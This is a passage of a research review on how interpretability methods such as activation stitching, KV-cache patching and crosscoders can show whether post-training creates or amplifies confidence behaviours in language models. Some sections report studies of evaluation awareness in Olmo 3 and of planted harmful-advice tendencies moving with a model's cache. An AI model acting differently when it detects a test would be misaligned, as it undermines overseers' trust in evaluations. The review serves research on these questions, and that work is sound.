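| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | 1.65 |
| Tulu DPO | 1.73 |
| Tulu Final | 2.20 |

A large late change need not depend on earlier ones. In OpenMath2, a model trained on mathematical problems, the late layers moved the margin on mathematical prompts by 3.43 when given the base model's states and by 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own. The interaction of −0.15 was indistinguishable from zero. On the general prompts in the table, the interaction was clearly negative, so the near-zero result holds only for the material the model trained on. Two versions of Llama that Zhou trained further on code and biomedical text had interactions of −0.002 and 0.018 on the general prompts, so additional training does not always make late changes depend on early ones.

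The Tulu figures rise most between SFT and DPO. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors also increased at each stage of the Tulu 3 recipe, but the two results don't establish that DPO makes confidence depend on both halves of the network. Zhou compared each checkpoint with the base model at the tokens where the two first disagreed, so the rows cover different tokens. Comparing the DPO checkpoint with the SFT checkpoint instead would isolate what DPO changed.

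Interactions were also positive in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, ranging from 1.25 for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.53 for Mistral-7B. On average, the tuned late layers added 0.76 to the margin when they received the base model's internal states and 2.44 when they received the tuned model's, an interaction of 1.68. They made the tuned model's token the most probable in 22% of cases with base states and 51% with tuned states. At least in these models, the late layers therefore do not produce the effects of instruction tuning on their own.

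These experiments measure changes in which token the models choose more than changes in confidence. If both models choose "Saskatoon", one with a probability of 0.40 and the other with 0.99, Zhou's procedure skips that token and goes to the first disagreement. A test of confidence would run the four combinations on questions where both models give the same answer, with the two candidates fixed in advance. For verbalized confidence, the margin could be the average logit of high ratings minus that of low ones.

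### Teaching the same answers with a made-up code

The released models differ in too many ways to show what causes a large interaction, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment. Zhou trained two copies of the same base model to give answers in one of four forms: plain text, JSON, XML or spelled backwards. One copy received an ordinary instruction for the form, while the other received a made-up code, such as "DAX", that meant nothing to the base model. The problems, answers and amount of training were the same for both copies. Zhou repeated this with three random seeds for each of two base models.

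| Base model | Interaction, ordinary instruction | Interaction, made-up code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The code raised the interaction in all six runs, by an average of 5.56 for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. Zhou interprets this to mean that the base model's early layers already recognize a request for JSON, so a change in later layers can use their output, while a new code needs early layers that have learned its meaning.

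This is one of the few cases where the experimenter knows that training added something, because the base model did not associate "DAX" with any form of answer. Yet two of Llama's three interactions for the code are negative, while instruction-tuned models that learned no such code have positive ones, so no particular value of the interaction identifies new learning. The experiment supports comparing two runs that differ in one respect, which is hard to arrange when studying confidence in models that others have already trained.

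### Tuning changes how a judgment uses the text

Laubrock comes closer to confidence by measuring how strongly a model prefers one of two answers. Six base models and their tuned versions judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The score for each text was the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). *Sensitivity* measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of text:

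$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUROC})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a sensitivity of 0, and 0.76 gives about 1. A negative value means that human texts tended to get the higher AI scores.

Simple classifiers could separate the texts well using the models' activations, but the models' answers separated them poorly. With identical prompts, tuning lowered sensitivity by 0.34 on average, and sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons.

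Laubrock then added a sentence to the prompt saying that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. An ideal observer's score would rise by ln 16, or 2.77, from the 20% prompt to the 80% prompt. The base models' scores rose by 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six tuned models rose by 3.67 to 10.93.

Part of this increase could be rescaling. The tuned models' scores also varied more from text to text, and multiplying all scores by a constant would increase both this variation and the response to the stated share. Dividing the response by the variation removes the constant. In a version of the test that named the human share first, OLMo 2's response rose from 1.35 to 4.37, but its response relative to the variation barely changed, from 2.5 to 2.4. Gemma 3 4B's response rose from 0.16 to 5.61, and its relative response from 0.8 to 4.2. Rescaling could explain the size of OLMo 2's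 increase but not all of Gemma's, because Gemma's response to the stated share grew by a larger factor than the variation between texts. Tuning also changed how OLMo 2 ranked the texts, which rescaling can't explain.

Laubrock used stitching and patching to find where the loss of sensitivity arose in two models that have checkpoints from each training stage. The first row for each model below gives results for the unchanged checkpoints on summaries of textbook chapters.

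| Model | Lower layers | Upper layers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Base (all 32 layers) / SFT (all 32) | – | 0.43 / −0.04 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Base, 8 layers | SFT | 0.59 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, 8 layers | Base | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Base (all 32 layers) / SFT (all 32) | – | −0.12 / −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Base, 16 layers | SFT | −0.01 |
| OLMo 2 7B | SFT, 6 layers | Base | −0.48 |

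Replacing only the base model's early layers with those of the tuned model was enough to reproduce the loss. This goes against the common assumption that tuning mainly changes the last layers.

At layer 16, swapping the states at the text's own positions had no effect in Apertus or OLMo 2, but swapping the states after the text, at the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference between the base and tuned models in both directions. With the base model's states at those later positions, the tuned Apertus went from −0.04 to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. In earlier layers, up to layer 12, the text's own states accounted for part of the drop in Apertus but none of it in OLMo 2. By the middle of the network, then, the base and tuned models differed in how they used the text to answer rather than in how they represented it.

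### The opposite result for negated statements

For statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", tuning improved the answers. SFT raised Laubrock's measure of sensitivity from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest possible value, in Apertus. In the stitching experiments, most of the improvement came from layers 9 to 16.

In OLMo 2, the improvement first appeared in the states of the statement itself. Copying only those states from the SFT model into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could use the new representation without modification. In Apertus, copying the statement's states transferred at most 23%, while copying the states after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. Two models can therefore gain the same ability in different places, so results from a single pair of checkpoints may not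 generalize.

Laubrock also tested whether the training data could determine the direction of such a change. Laubrock trained copies of OLMo 2's base model on the same 20,000 conversations, and for some copies added about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles, with either correct or random labels. The table shows the resulting sensitivity.

| Texts | No judgments | Random labels | Correct labels |
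|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training with correct labels improved the models' judgments of most texts but made their judgments of chat messages worse than chance. A classifier fitted to the base model's activations on news articles also ranked the chat messages in reverse. The trained models' scores for individual messages had a correlation of 0.68 with the classifier's, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Training apparently connected a signal already present in the base model to the answer, and the models then used that signal even on chat messages, where it was misleading.

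This is good evidence that rerouting can happen, and it comes from a controlled change in the training data. It is less informative about confidence because sensitivity, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. In this study, only the responses to the stated share of AI texts measure how extreme the scores became.

### Swapping the stored prompt

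The role of the positions after the text also raises the question of whether tuning changes how a model processes the prompt or how it generates the answer. At each layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to find and retrieve that token's information. Models store these vectors in a *KV cache* to avoid reprocessing the prompt for every new token. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had one model generate an answer from another model's cache.

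They trained three assistant models on 12 narrow tasks and swapped caches between each model's versions from before and after this training. The results depended on the kind of behaviour:

- Habits of style, such as always answering in German or refusing every request, mostly moved with the cache. The untrained version showed them when it used the trained version's cache, and the trained version mostly lost them when it used the untrained version's.
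- Tendencies such as giving harmful advice also moved, though less completely. With the whole cache swapped, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, compared with 7.2% for the trained version.
- Skills such as extracting records from text mostly stayed with the weights that generated the answer.

Swapping states at a few positions, notably the system prompt and the chat-format markers, produced most of the effect. Including the last prompt token in the swap made a large difference for harmful advice. These tokens are identical in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that training stores the behaviour at positions the model always sees. This is consistent with the finding that some chat-only latents respond to the chat-format markers.

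The starting models were already assistants, and no task measured confidence. Models trained with higher learning rates, or with all their weights updated, also relied less on their caches, so the division may be weaker after ordinary preference tuning. The method could still help locate a change in confidence. If the base model gave "Saskatoon" a wide margin when using the tuned model's cache for the question and chat markers, much of the change would lie in how the tuned model processes the prompt. If the margin stayed narrow, much of the change would lie in what the tuned model computes as it answers.

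### A null result on carried digits

A swap that has no effect is hard to interpret, as an experiment on addition shows. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared the SFT and final versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, both of which write out their working. Classifiers could partly detect from the activations whether a column had received a carried 1. Dalton then tried to change the carry by inserting states from a matched problem with the opposite carry, using pairs whose answers should differ in only one digit.

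Each patch had a control. Dalton also inserted states from the *same* problem, computed by the checkpoint that supplied the patch, and subtracted the result:

$$\Delta_{\text{carry}} = m(h_{\text{opposite carry}}) - m(h_{\text{same input}})$$

Here $m$ is the log-probability of the digit implied by the new carry minus the log-probability of the original digit. The subtraction removes any disruption caused only by combining two checkpoints.

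In 64 test pairs, replacing the states of eight tokens at layer 27 had average effects of −0.006 within the SFT model and −0.016 within the final model, and never produced the complete predicted answer. In an exploratory set of 15 pairs from the models' own working, the effects were positive (0.21 to 0.38) but almost the same whether the states came from the same checkpoint or the other one. The interaction was close to zero.

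Dalton takes the results as evidence against one simple account, in which training after SFT adds a carry signal that the tested patches can isolate. The patch failed even within a single checkpoint, so the main test had no working effect to compare between checkpoints. The near-zero interaction therefore doesn't show that the checkpoints compute carries in the same way. The carry might depend on more tokens or layers than the patch replaced. A study of confidence would face the same problem, so it should first show that its patch changes confidence within each checkpoint. The experiment also leaves out the pretrained base model, so it can't show what SFT changed.

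### Where a swap can mislead

Hybrid networks can behave in ways that neither parent does. In Laubrock's experiments, a hybrid with Apertus's tuned lower layers and base upper layers judged authorship worse than either the base model or the SFT model. Six of the 18 Apertus hybrids fell reliably outside the range of their parents. Hybrids behaved normally on a control task about facts, but both parents did well on that task and were close to chance on authorship, where a small disturbance can change how the model ranks the texts. Some swaps break the model more visibly. In one of Loos and Eberle's tasks, 17% to 41% of answers collapsed into repetition when the trained model used the untrained version's whole cache.

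Zhou checked for one possible cause, a rotation of the coordinates between the two models. Correcting for the best-fitting rotation changed the average interaction only from 1.61 to 1.62. This rules out a general mismatch, but an unfamiliar state could still trigger a computation that neither model performs in normal use.

The choice of measure can reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose the four logit margins are 0 for the base model, 2 for each hybrid and 5 for the tuned model. The late change adds 2 logits after base states and 3 after tuned ones, so the interaction is 1. With only two candidates, these margins correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.99. The late change then adds 0.38 after base states and 0.11 after tuned ones, so the interaction is −0.27. Logit margins are usually the better choice for confidence, because a probability near 1 can't rise much further,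 but a reader who cares about a threshold of 0.95 needs the probabilities too.

The result also depends on which tokens are measured. In Zhou's experiment with the made-up code, the increase for Qwen was 5.56 when measured against a competing token but 2.15 for the target token's logit alone. For Llama, the two figures were nearly the same. Among released models, the interaction at randomly chosen later disagreements was 56% as large as at the first disagreement.

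Patching also requires the same tokens at the same positions, which is awkward when the tuned model normally receives a chat format and the base model doesn't. Zhou and Laubrock used plain prompts for both. But in Huang and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B, most of the extra confident errors disappeared with a plain prompt, so swapping states on plain prompts could miss most of the effect. Using the chat format for both models makes the tokens match, but it gives the base model markers that may have been rare in its training data. Running the swap with each format would show whether the conclusion depends on the format.

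A patch from a different question needs a control patch from the same question. If inserting the tuned model's state for an easy question raises the base model's confidence on a hard one, the state may carry confidence from the easy question, or tuned states may raise the base model's confidence regardless of the question. Inserting the tuned model's state for the hard question would distinguish between these explanations.

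### Why a successful swap does not prove a new mechanism

Like adding a tuned model's latent to the base model, a successful patch shows that the base model can respond to a signal, but not whether the base model already produced a weaker version of it. The layer where the patch works doesn't show this either. As Laubrock points out, a patch transfers everything accumulated at a position from the layers below, so it shows where the difference is at that layer, but not which computation produced it.

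A positive interaction is just as ambiguous. In the invented example, the four margins were 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 and 3.0. Suppose the base model's early layers produce a confidence signal of strength 1, and its late layers multiply it by 0.088 and add a fixed margin of 0.412. Tuning strengthens the signal to 4.4 and raises the multiplier to 0.588.

| Early layers | Late layers | Calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
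| Base | Base | 0.412 + 1 × 0.088 | 0.5 |
| Base | Tuned | 0.412 + 1 × 0.588 | 1.0 |
| Tuned | Base | 0.412 + 4.4 × 0.088 | 0.8 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 0.412 + 4.4 × 0.588 | 3.0 |

These are the same four margins, with the same interaction of 1.7, although tuning only strengthened a signal and a connection that the base model already had. The interaction arises because the two increases multiply. A new mechanism could give the same results if the late change added 0.5 by itself, the early change added 0.3, and the remaining 1.7 came from a newly learned signal that only the tuned early layers produce and only the tuned late layers use.

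An interaction of zero doesn't rule out a new mechanism. Tuning could add a late-layer component that uses early states tuning left unchanged to detect requests for a single fact, then widens the margin by 2. The component would add 2 whether the late layers received base or tuned states, so the interaction would be zero even though the base model lacks it.

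## Can the methods together tell a new confidence behaviour from an amplified one?

Together, the methods can often identify rescaling and amplification. They are much worse at distinguishing a new mechanism from rerouting, because that requires showing that the base model never uses a given signal, whatever the text. Nobody appears to have applied all four methods to the same change in confidence, so the predictions below are based on how the methods work.

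### What each explanation predicts

A dagger (†) marks results that rerouting and a new mechanism both predict. A double dagger (‡) marks results that amplification predicts too. The first row assumes that training scaled the logits only after the last layer.

| Explanation | Output probabilities | Crosscoder | Autoencoder trained on the base model | Swapped states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | One temperature recovers the base model's probabilities | Shared latents of equal strength | Same latents, same strength | Swapping earlier states changes nothing |
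| Amplification | No single temperature fits every question ‡ | Shared latent, stronger in the tuned model | Same latent, stronger on the same text | The tuned state raises the base model's confidence ‡ |
| Rerouting | No single temperature fits every question ‡ | Tuned-only latent † | Old latent, active on new text | The tuned state raises the base model's confidence ‡ |
| New mechanism | No single temperature fits every question ‡ | Tuned-only latent † | No matching latent | The tuned state raises the base model's confidence ‡ |

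Output probabilities can only distinguish rescaling from the other cases, and even a perfect temperature fit doesn't rule out a new late component that copies the current ranking of answers. A crosscoder can also identify amplification if Latent Scaling corrects for shrinkage, but it can't distinguish between the last two rows, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* recommends crosscoders as a first step, followed by validation with other methods.

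Telling rerouting from a new mechanism therefore depends on the autoencoder. It may miss an old signal that is faint or has rotated, which makes the signal look new. It may also rebuild a new direction from several old latents, which makes the direction look old. Swapping states tests whether the signal affects confidence at all, but not whether the mechanism is new.

The table covers rerouting onto new inputs. If an existing signal instead reaches the answer by a new path, both dictionaries may show no change, and only swapping the later layers would reveal the difference.

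### What "already had" can mean

The claim that a base model already had a confidence behaviour can mean three things:

- The base model produces the behaviour when someone samples from it or gives it a suitable prompt.
- Its activations contain the signal behind the behaviour, whether or not the signal affects the output.
- Its components can use the signal when a researcher supplies it.

A model can meet one of these conditions without the others. Several base models in Laubrock's study represented whether a negated statement was true but didn't use that information in their answers. In the baking experiment by Kassem and colleagues, the starting model agreed with a false claim once they added the tuned model's latent, though it had probably never produced that signal itself. A base model that sees examples with ratings of 95% may copy the number without assessing anything.

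Amplification requires the signal to be in the base model's activations on the same questions, so the ability to use a supplied signal isn't enough.

### Elicitation, creation and the sampling budget

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes distinguishing amplified behaviours from new ones by what the base model can already produce. It calls the behaviours a model can produce within a limited budget the model's *accessible support*. Training that makes those behaviours more frequent is *elicitation*, and training that brings other behaviours within reach is *creation*. The definition needs a budget because softmax gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability.

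Even elicitation can change behaviour dramatically. RLHF usually maximizes reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from a reference model. At the ideal solution, the odds between two replies $a$ and $b$ are

$$\ln \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \ln \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the reference model's probability, $q$ is the trained model's and $R$ is the reward. Suppose the reference model gives a rating of "95%" a probability of 0.01 and "50%" a probability of 0.20. If the higher rating earns 0.5 more reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds go from 20 to 1 against "95%" to about 7 to 1 in its favour.

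Li and Liu would call this elicitation, but elicitation is not the same as amplification. The formula describes only the outputs, and training could have produced the new odds either by strengthening an old signal or by building a new component.

The verdict also depends on how many samples one draws. The table shows the chance of seeing "95%" at least once.

| Probability of "95%" per sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
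|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the base model produces the rating with a probability of 0.01, a researcher who draws ten samples will probably conclude that tuning created the rating, while one who draws 1,000 will conclude that tuning elicited it. A prompt that raises the probability to 0.3 would reverse the first researcher's conclusion without any change to the model.

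This test works especially poorly for ratings. Qu (2026) warns in *Primitives and Paths* that large samples produce correct answers by accident when there are few possible answers. A model that picked whole numbers from 0 to 100 at random would have a 99% chance of producing 95 at least once in 500 samples. Requiring a pattern instead, such as a rating of 95% on at least 90 of 100 obscure questions, is too strict. A base model that gave this rating half the time would almost never meet that standard, although it would clearly be capable of the behaviour.

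The probability itself is a better measure for short ratings. Researchers can calculate it from the logits, so it doesn't depend on the number of samples, though it still depends on the prompt. Measuring hedges in free text still requires sampling, because hedges can take too many forms to list.

Studies of reasoning show that the budget of tokens or attempts can change how base and tuned models compare. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) compared tuned models with their base models on school mathematics. The tuned model did better in 16 of 30 comparisons with a limit of 256 tokens per answer, but in only six with 1,024 tokens. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), the largest base models often solved more problems than their tuned versions when both had many attempts. Base models with three to four billion parameters never caught up within the budget, partly because they lacked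 basic skills such as writing well-formed tool calls. A small base model could likewise fail to give a confidence rating because it can't follow the format.

Making a tuned model's outputs as varied as the base model's doesn't remove such differences. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers raised the tuned model's temperature to match the base model's entropy. This narrowed the gap in how many problems the two models solved over many attempts, but didn't close it.

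### Can a base model state its confidence?

Base models can give ratings, but the ratings depend heavily on the prompt. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) showed three pairs of models multiple-choice questions with the answer each model had chosen, and asked for the probability that that answer was right. They gave no examples and restricted the output to a number. The table shows average ratings for three sets of questions.

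| Model | ARC-Easy (school science), base → tuned | MMLU, base → tuned | CommonsenseQA, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% → 60% | 60% → 69% | 27% → 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% → 94% | 85% → 92% | 48% → 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% → 90% | 48% → 92% | 47% → 91% |

Tuning raised the average confidence rating every time, but the base models' averages bore little relation to accuracy. Qwen's base model gave its lowest ratings on CommonsenseQA, where it got the most questions right (85%). Llama's averages stayed between 47% and 49% while its accuracy ranged from 64% to 82%. Because responses were restricted to numbers, the experiment also can't show whether base models would offer a rating unprompted.

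Zhang and colleagues gave base models two solved examples, each with a rating from 0 to 10. They used low example ratings (4 and 5, or 5 and 6) because very high ones pushed the models' own ratings up. Even so, the smaller base models mostly answered 8 or 10. With this prompt, a tendency towards high ratings seems to exist before tuning, but the Llama results without examples suggest that tuning added it.

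The two studies' calibration results also differ. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the ratings had a higher ECE in tuned models (0.287) than in base models (0.191). In Proskurina and colleagues' tests, tuning lowered ECE in six of nine comparisons, mainly because several base models had rated their answers too low. On ARC-Easy, for example, Llama's base model gave its answers an average rating of 49%, but 82% of them were correct.

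Prompting is therefore a useful control only if both checkpoints receive the same prompts with several sets of example ratings. The tuned model needs the examples because they can change its ratings too. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that three examples slightly improved the Brier scores of three tuned models' ratings on school mathematics but worsened them on TriviaQA.

If a base model's confidence ratings rise and fall with those in the examples but are the same for easy and obscure questions, the model is probably copying the examples. If its ratings are high on obscure questions regardless of the examples, it already tended to give high ratings before tuning.

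### Following a signal from stage to stage

Laubrock cites a case of amplification whose method could be used to track confidence through training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a signal of being under evaluation in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, where the two prompts in each pair differed only in whether they presented the situation as a test or as ordinary use. For each checkpoint, they took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt as a direction, then tested whether it could separate benchmark questions from real user messages.

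It could do this in the base models, did it better after SFT, and changed little after that. The table shows how often the models' replies contained at least a weak sign that they might be in a test.

| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

This is good evidence that the signal existed before SFT, but weaker evidence that SFT amplified it. Heidari and colleagues measured how well the direction separated the prompts, and separation can improve if the noise shrinks while the signal stays the same. The direction also moved between the base and SFT checkpoints, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 in the smaller model (about 44 degrees) and 0.83 in the larger one (about 34 degrees). Among the later checkpoints, the similarity was at least 0.998. Some of the early shift may come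 from the chat format, because they took the activation at the prompt's last token, which may differ between the base and tuned models.

The signal's correlation with signs of awareness in individual replies was also weak. It stayed below 0.19 across all layers and models, about the same as for random directions. Adding the direction to the activations did make the models mention tests more. According to the abstract, this effect grew at every stage, but in the 32-billion-parameter model it was strongest in the base checkpoint.

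A study of confidence should therefore measure both checkpoints along both directions, and record the signal's strength as well as how well it separates questions. It should track stated confidence separately.

Another study of Olmo 3 shows why. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured how often the 32-billion-parameter model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate was about 1.2% at the end of pretraining. It rose during SFT, dropped sharply with DPO and rose again during reinforcement learning. Heidari and colleagues saw no drop with DPO in the model of the same size. The prompts may explain the difference, since Bharadwaj and Kirk used mostly harmful requests and Heidari and colleagues used questions from an honesty benchmark.

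Knowing the stage doesn't reveal the cause, either. Bharadwaj and Kirk found mentions of testing in 21% of the SFT replies they checked, compared with 8% of the preferred DPO replies and 1.6% of the rejected ones. They suggest that DPO lowered the rate because even the preferred replies mentioned tests less often than the SFT replies. But a comment on their post points out that DPO works on the difference between preferred and rejected replies, which should have pushed the rate up, so the cause of the drop is still unclear.

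### One case through three checkpoints

Suppose a DPO model reports 95% confidence on questions about obscure villages (all numbers here are invented). Researchers ask all three checkpoints to rate their confidence in the same fixed answers, 30% of which are right. They also have an autoencoder trained on the base model, one of whose latents tracks high confidence.

| Test | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
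| Average rating without examples | Rarely gives one | 50% | 95% |
| Average rating after two examples, rated 50% and 60% | 45% | 48% | 95% |
| ECE of the ratings after examples | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Most probable rating after examples | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Strength of the latent on these questions | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The prompting test shows that SFT taught the model to give a rating without examples, and DPO raised the rating. ECE rises with DPO while accuracy stays the same, so the increase in ECE must come from the ratings. Rescaling can't explain the higher ratings because the most probable rating changes. The latent is active on the same questions in every checkpoint and triples in strength with DPO, which points to amplification.

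Patching then tests whether the latent affects the rating. Copying its contribution from the DPO model into the base model raises the average rating from 45% to 85%. The reverse patch lowers the DPO model's rating from 95% to 52%, and patching random latents changes almost nothing. DPO therefore seems to have produced most of the 50-point increase by amplifying an existing signal.

Each row below changes one finding and keeps the others where possible.

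| Changed finding | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The latent has a strength of 0 on these questions in the base model, but 3 in reference articles | Rerouting |
| Researchers find the latent only in the DPO model, and its direction is inactive on all the base-model text they search | A new mechanism, or an old signal that the search missed |
| Removing the added strength from the DPO model leaves its rating at 95% | The latent isn't necessary, and the cause is unknown |
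| The latent already has a strength of 3 after SFT, though the rating is still 48% | SFT amplified the signal, and DPO connected it to the rating |
| The base model's most probable rating is already 95%, and one temperature fits every question | Rescaling of the outputs, possibly through the stronger latent |

### Are "new" and "amplified" only ends of a scale?

A critic could reject the question. If a signal has a strength of 0.02 in the base model and 3 in the tuned one, the choice between calling it new and calling it amplified 150-fold seems arbitrary. Qu makes a similar point about skills, describing the ways that training improves a model as regions of a continuous space with no sharp boundaries.

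Whether a behaviour counts as new or amplified also depends on the level of description. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on single-step rewriting rules, such as turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. The model learned shortcuts that weren't in its pretraining data, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

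The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. A model that solves a given problem 0.3% of the time would fail all 1,024 attempts about 5% of the time. The shortcuts count as new if we compare whole procedures, although they combine old rules.

Whether a confidence behaviour counts as new can likewise depend on the level of description. Suppose tuning links an existing detector for requests about a single fact to an existing tendency to give high ratings. This would be rerouting at the level of individual signals, but the whole circuit could be called a new mechanism.

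The objection is right about the labels, but the two cases still lead to different predictions, which we can test without agreeing on a boundary between "new" and "amplified". If training amplified a faint signal, questions where the base model had slightly more of that signal should gain more confidence during tuning. If the 0.02 was only accidental overlap with another concept, it shouldn't predict which questions change.

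The starting model can also affect the result. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) applied reinforcement learning with the same data to two models. One had learned the separate skills a task required, and the other had memorized examples of the complete task. Even with 512 attempts per problem, the first model performed better after training than before, while the second model's advantage over its starting point disappeared. In a similar test of confidence, researchers could weaken the suspected signal in one of two copies of a base model, then tune both on the same data. If the intact copy became overconfident sooner, tuning would probably have built on that signal.

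### Checkpoints, matched runs and seeds

Checkpoints saved during each training stage would show the order in which changes occurred. If a model's ratings rose 500 steps before the suspected latent grew stronger, the latent couldn't have caused the initial rise. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, training first strengthened the old rules, and shortcuts overtook them only after about 12,500 steps. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed this. When developers don't release such checkpoints, others can sometimes recreate them. For example, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* provides five checkpoints from a rerun of the first 100 SFT steps.

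Matched training runs would help find the cause. Researchers could run DPO twice from the same SFT checkpoint. The first run would use the original preference pairs. The second would replace each pair whose preferred reply sounds more confident with a pair on a similar topic whose two replies sound equally confident. If ratings rose as much in both runs, the increase would not require a preference for confident wording. Laubrock's training study used a similar design for judgments of authorship.

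Each run also needs to be repeated with several random seeds. In Zhou's experiment with made-up codes, the effect in Qwen was about three times as large with one seed as with another, so a difference between two single runs could be due to chance rather than the data.

### Planting cases with a known origin

Planting confidence behaviours in models would let researchers check the methods' classifications against a known answer. Most existing tests measure something else. Kassem and colleagues, for example, counted a method as successful if it found a latent that could steer the planted behaviour, regardless of the behaviour's origin.

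A better test could use invented towns, assigned at random to list A or list B. Researchers would continue pretraining an open base model on text about these towns and then tune it to state 95% confidence in answers about list A towns and 50% in answers about list B towns.

| Planted origin | Ratings in the added pretraining text | Ratings after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | A: 60%, B: 50%, after plain questions | A: 95%, B: 50%, after plain questions |
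| Rerouted | A: 95%, B: 50%, in quiz tables; 50% for both after plain questions | A: 95%, B: 50%, after plain questions |
| New | 50% for both lists everywhere | A: 95%, B: 50%, after plain questions |

The tuned models would give the same ratings after plain questions, so those ratings couldn't show the behaviour's origin. In the last case, random assignment guarantees that the base model has no systematic signal separating the lists, although it could already write "95%". Doubling the unembedding matrix would add a case of exact rescaling without any training.

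A second team should classify the models without knowing their origins. With twelve models, four of each kind in the table, random guessing would get eight or more right only about 2% of the time. The tuning data should also include many ordinary preference pairs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests that training on the ratings alone would make the planted behaviour unusually easy to find.

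Researchers could test how faint a base signal the methods can detect by varying the amplified case. They would lower list A's pretraining rating from 60% to 55% and then 51%, and note where the verdict changes from "amplified" to "new". If the verdict changed at 55%, failing to find a signal in a real base model would not rule out a difference of five points.
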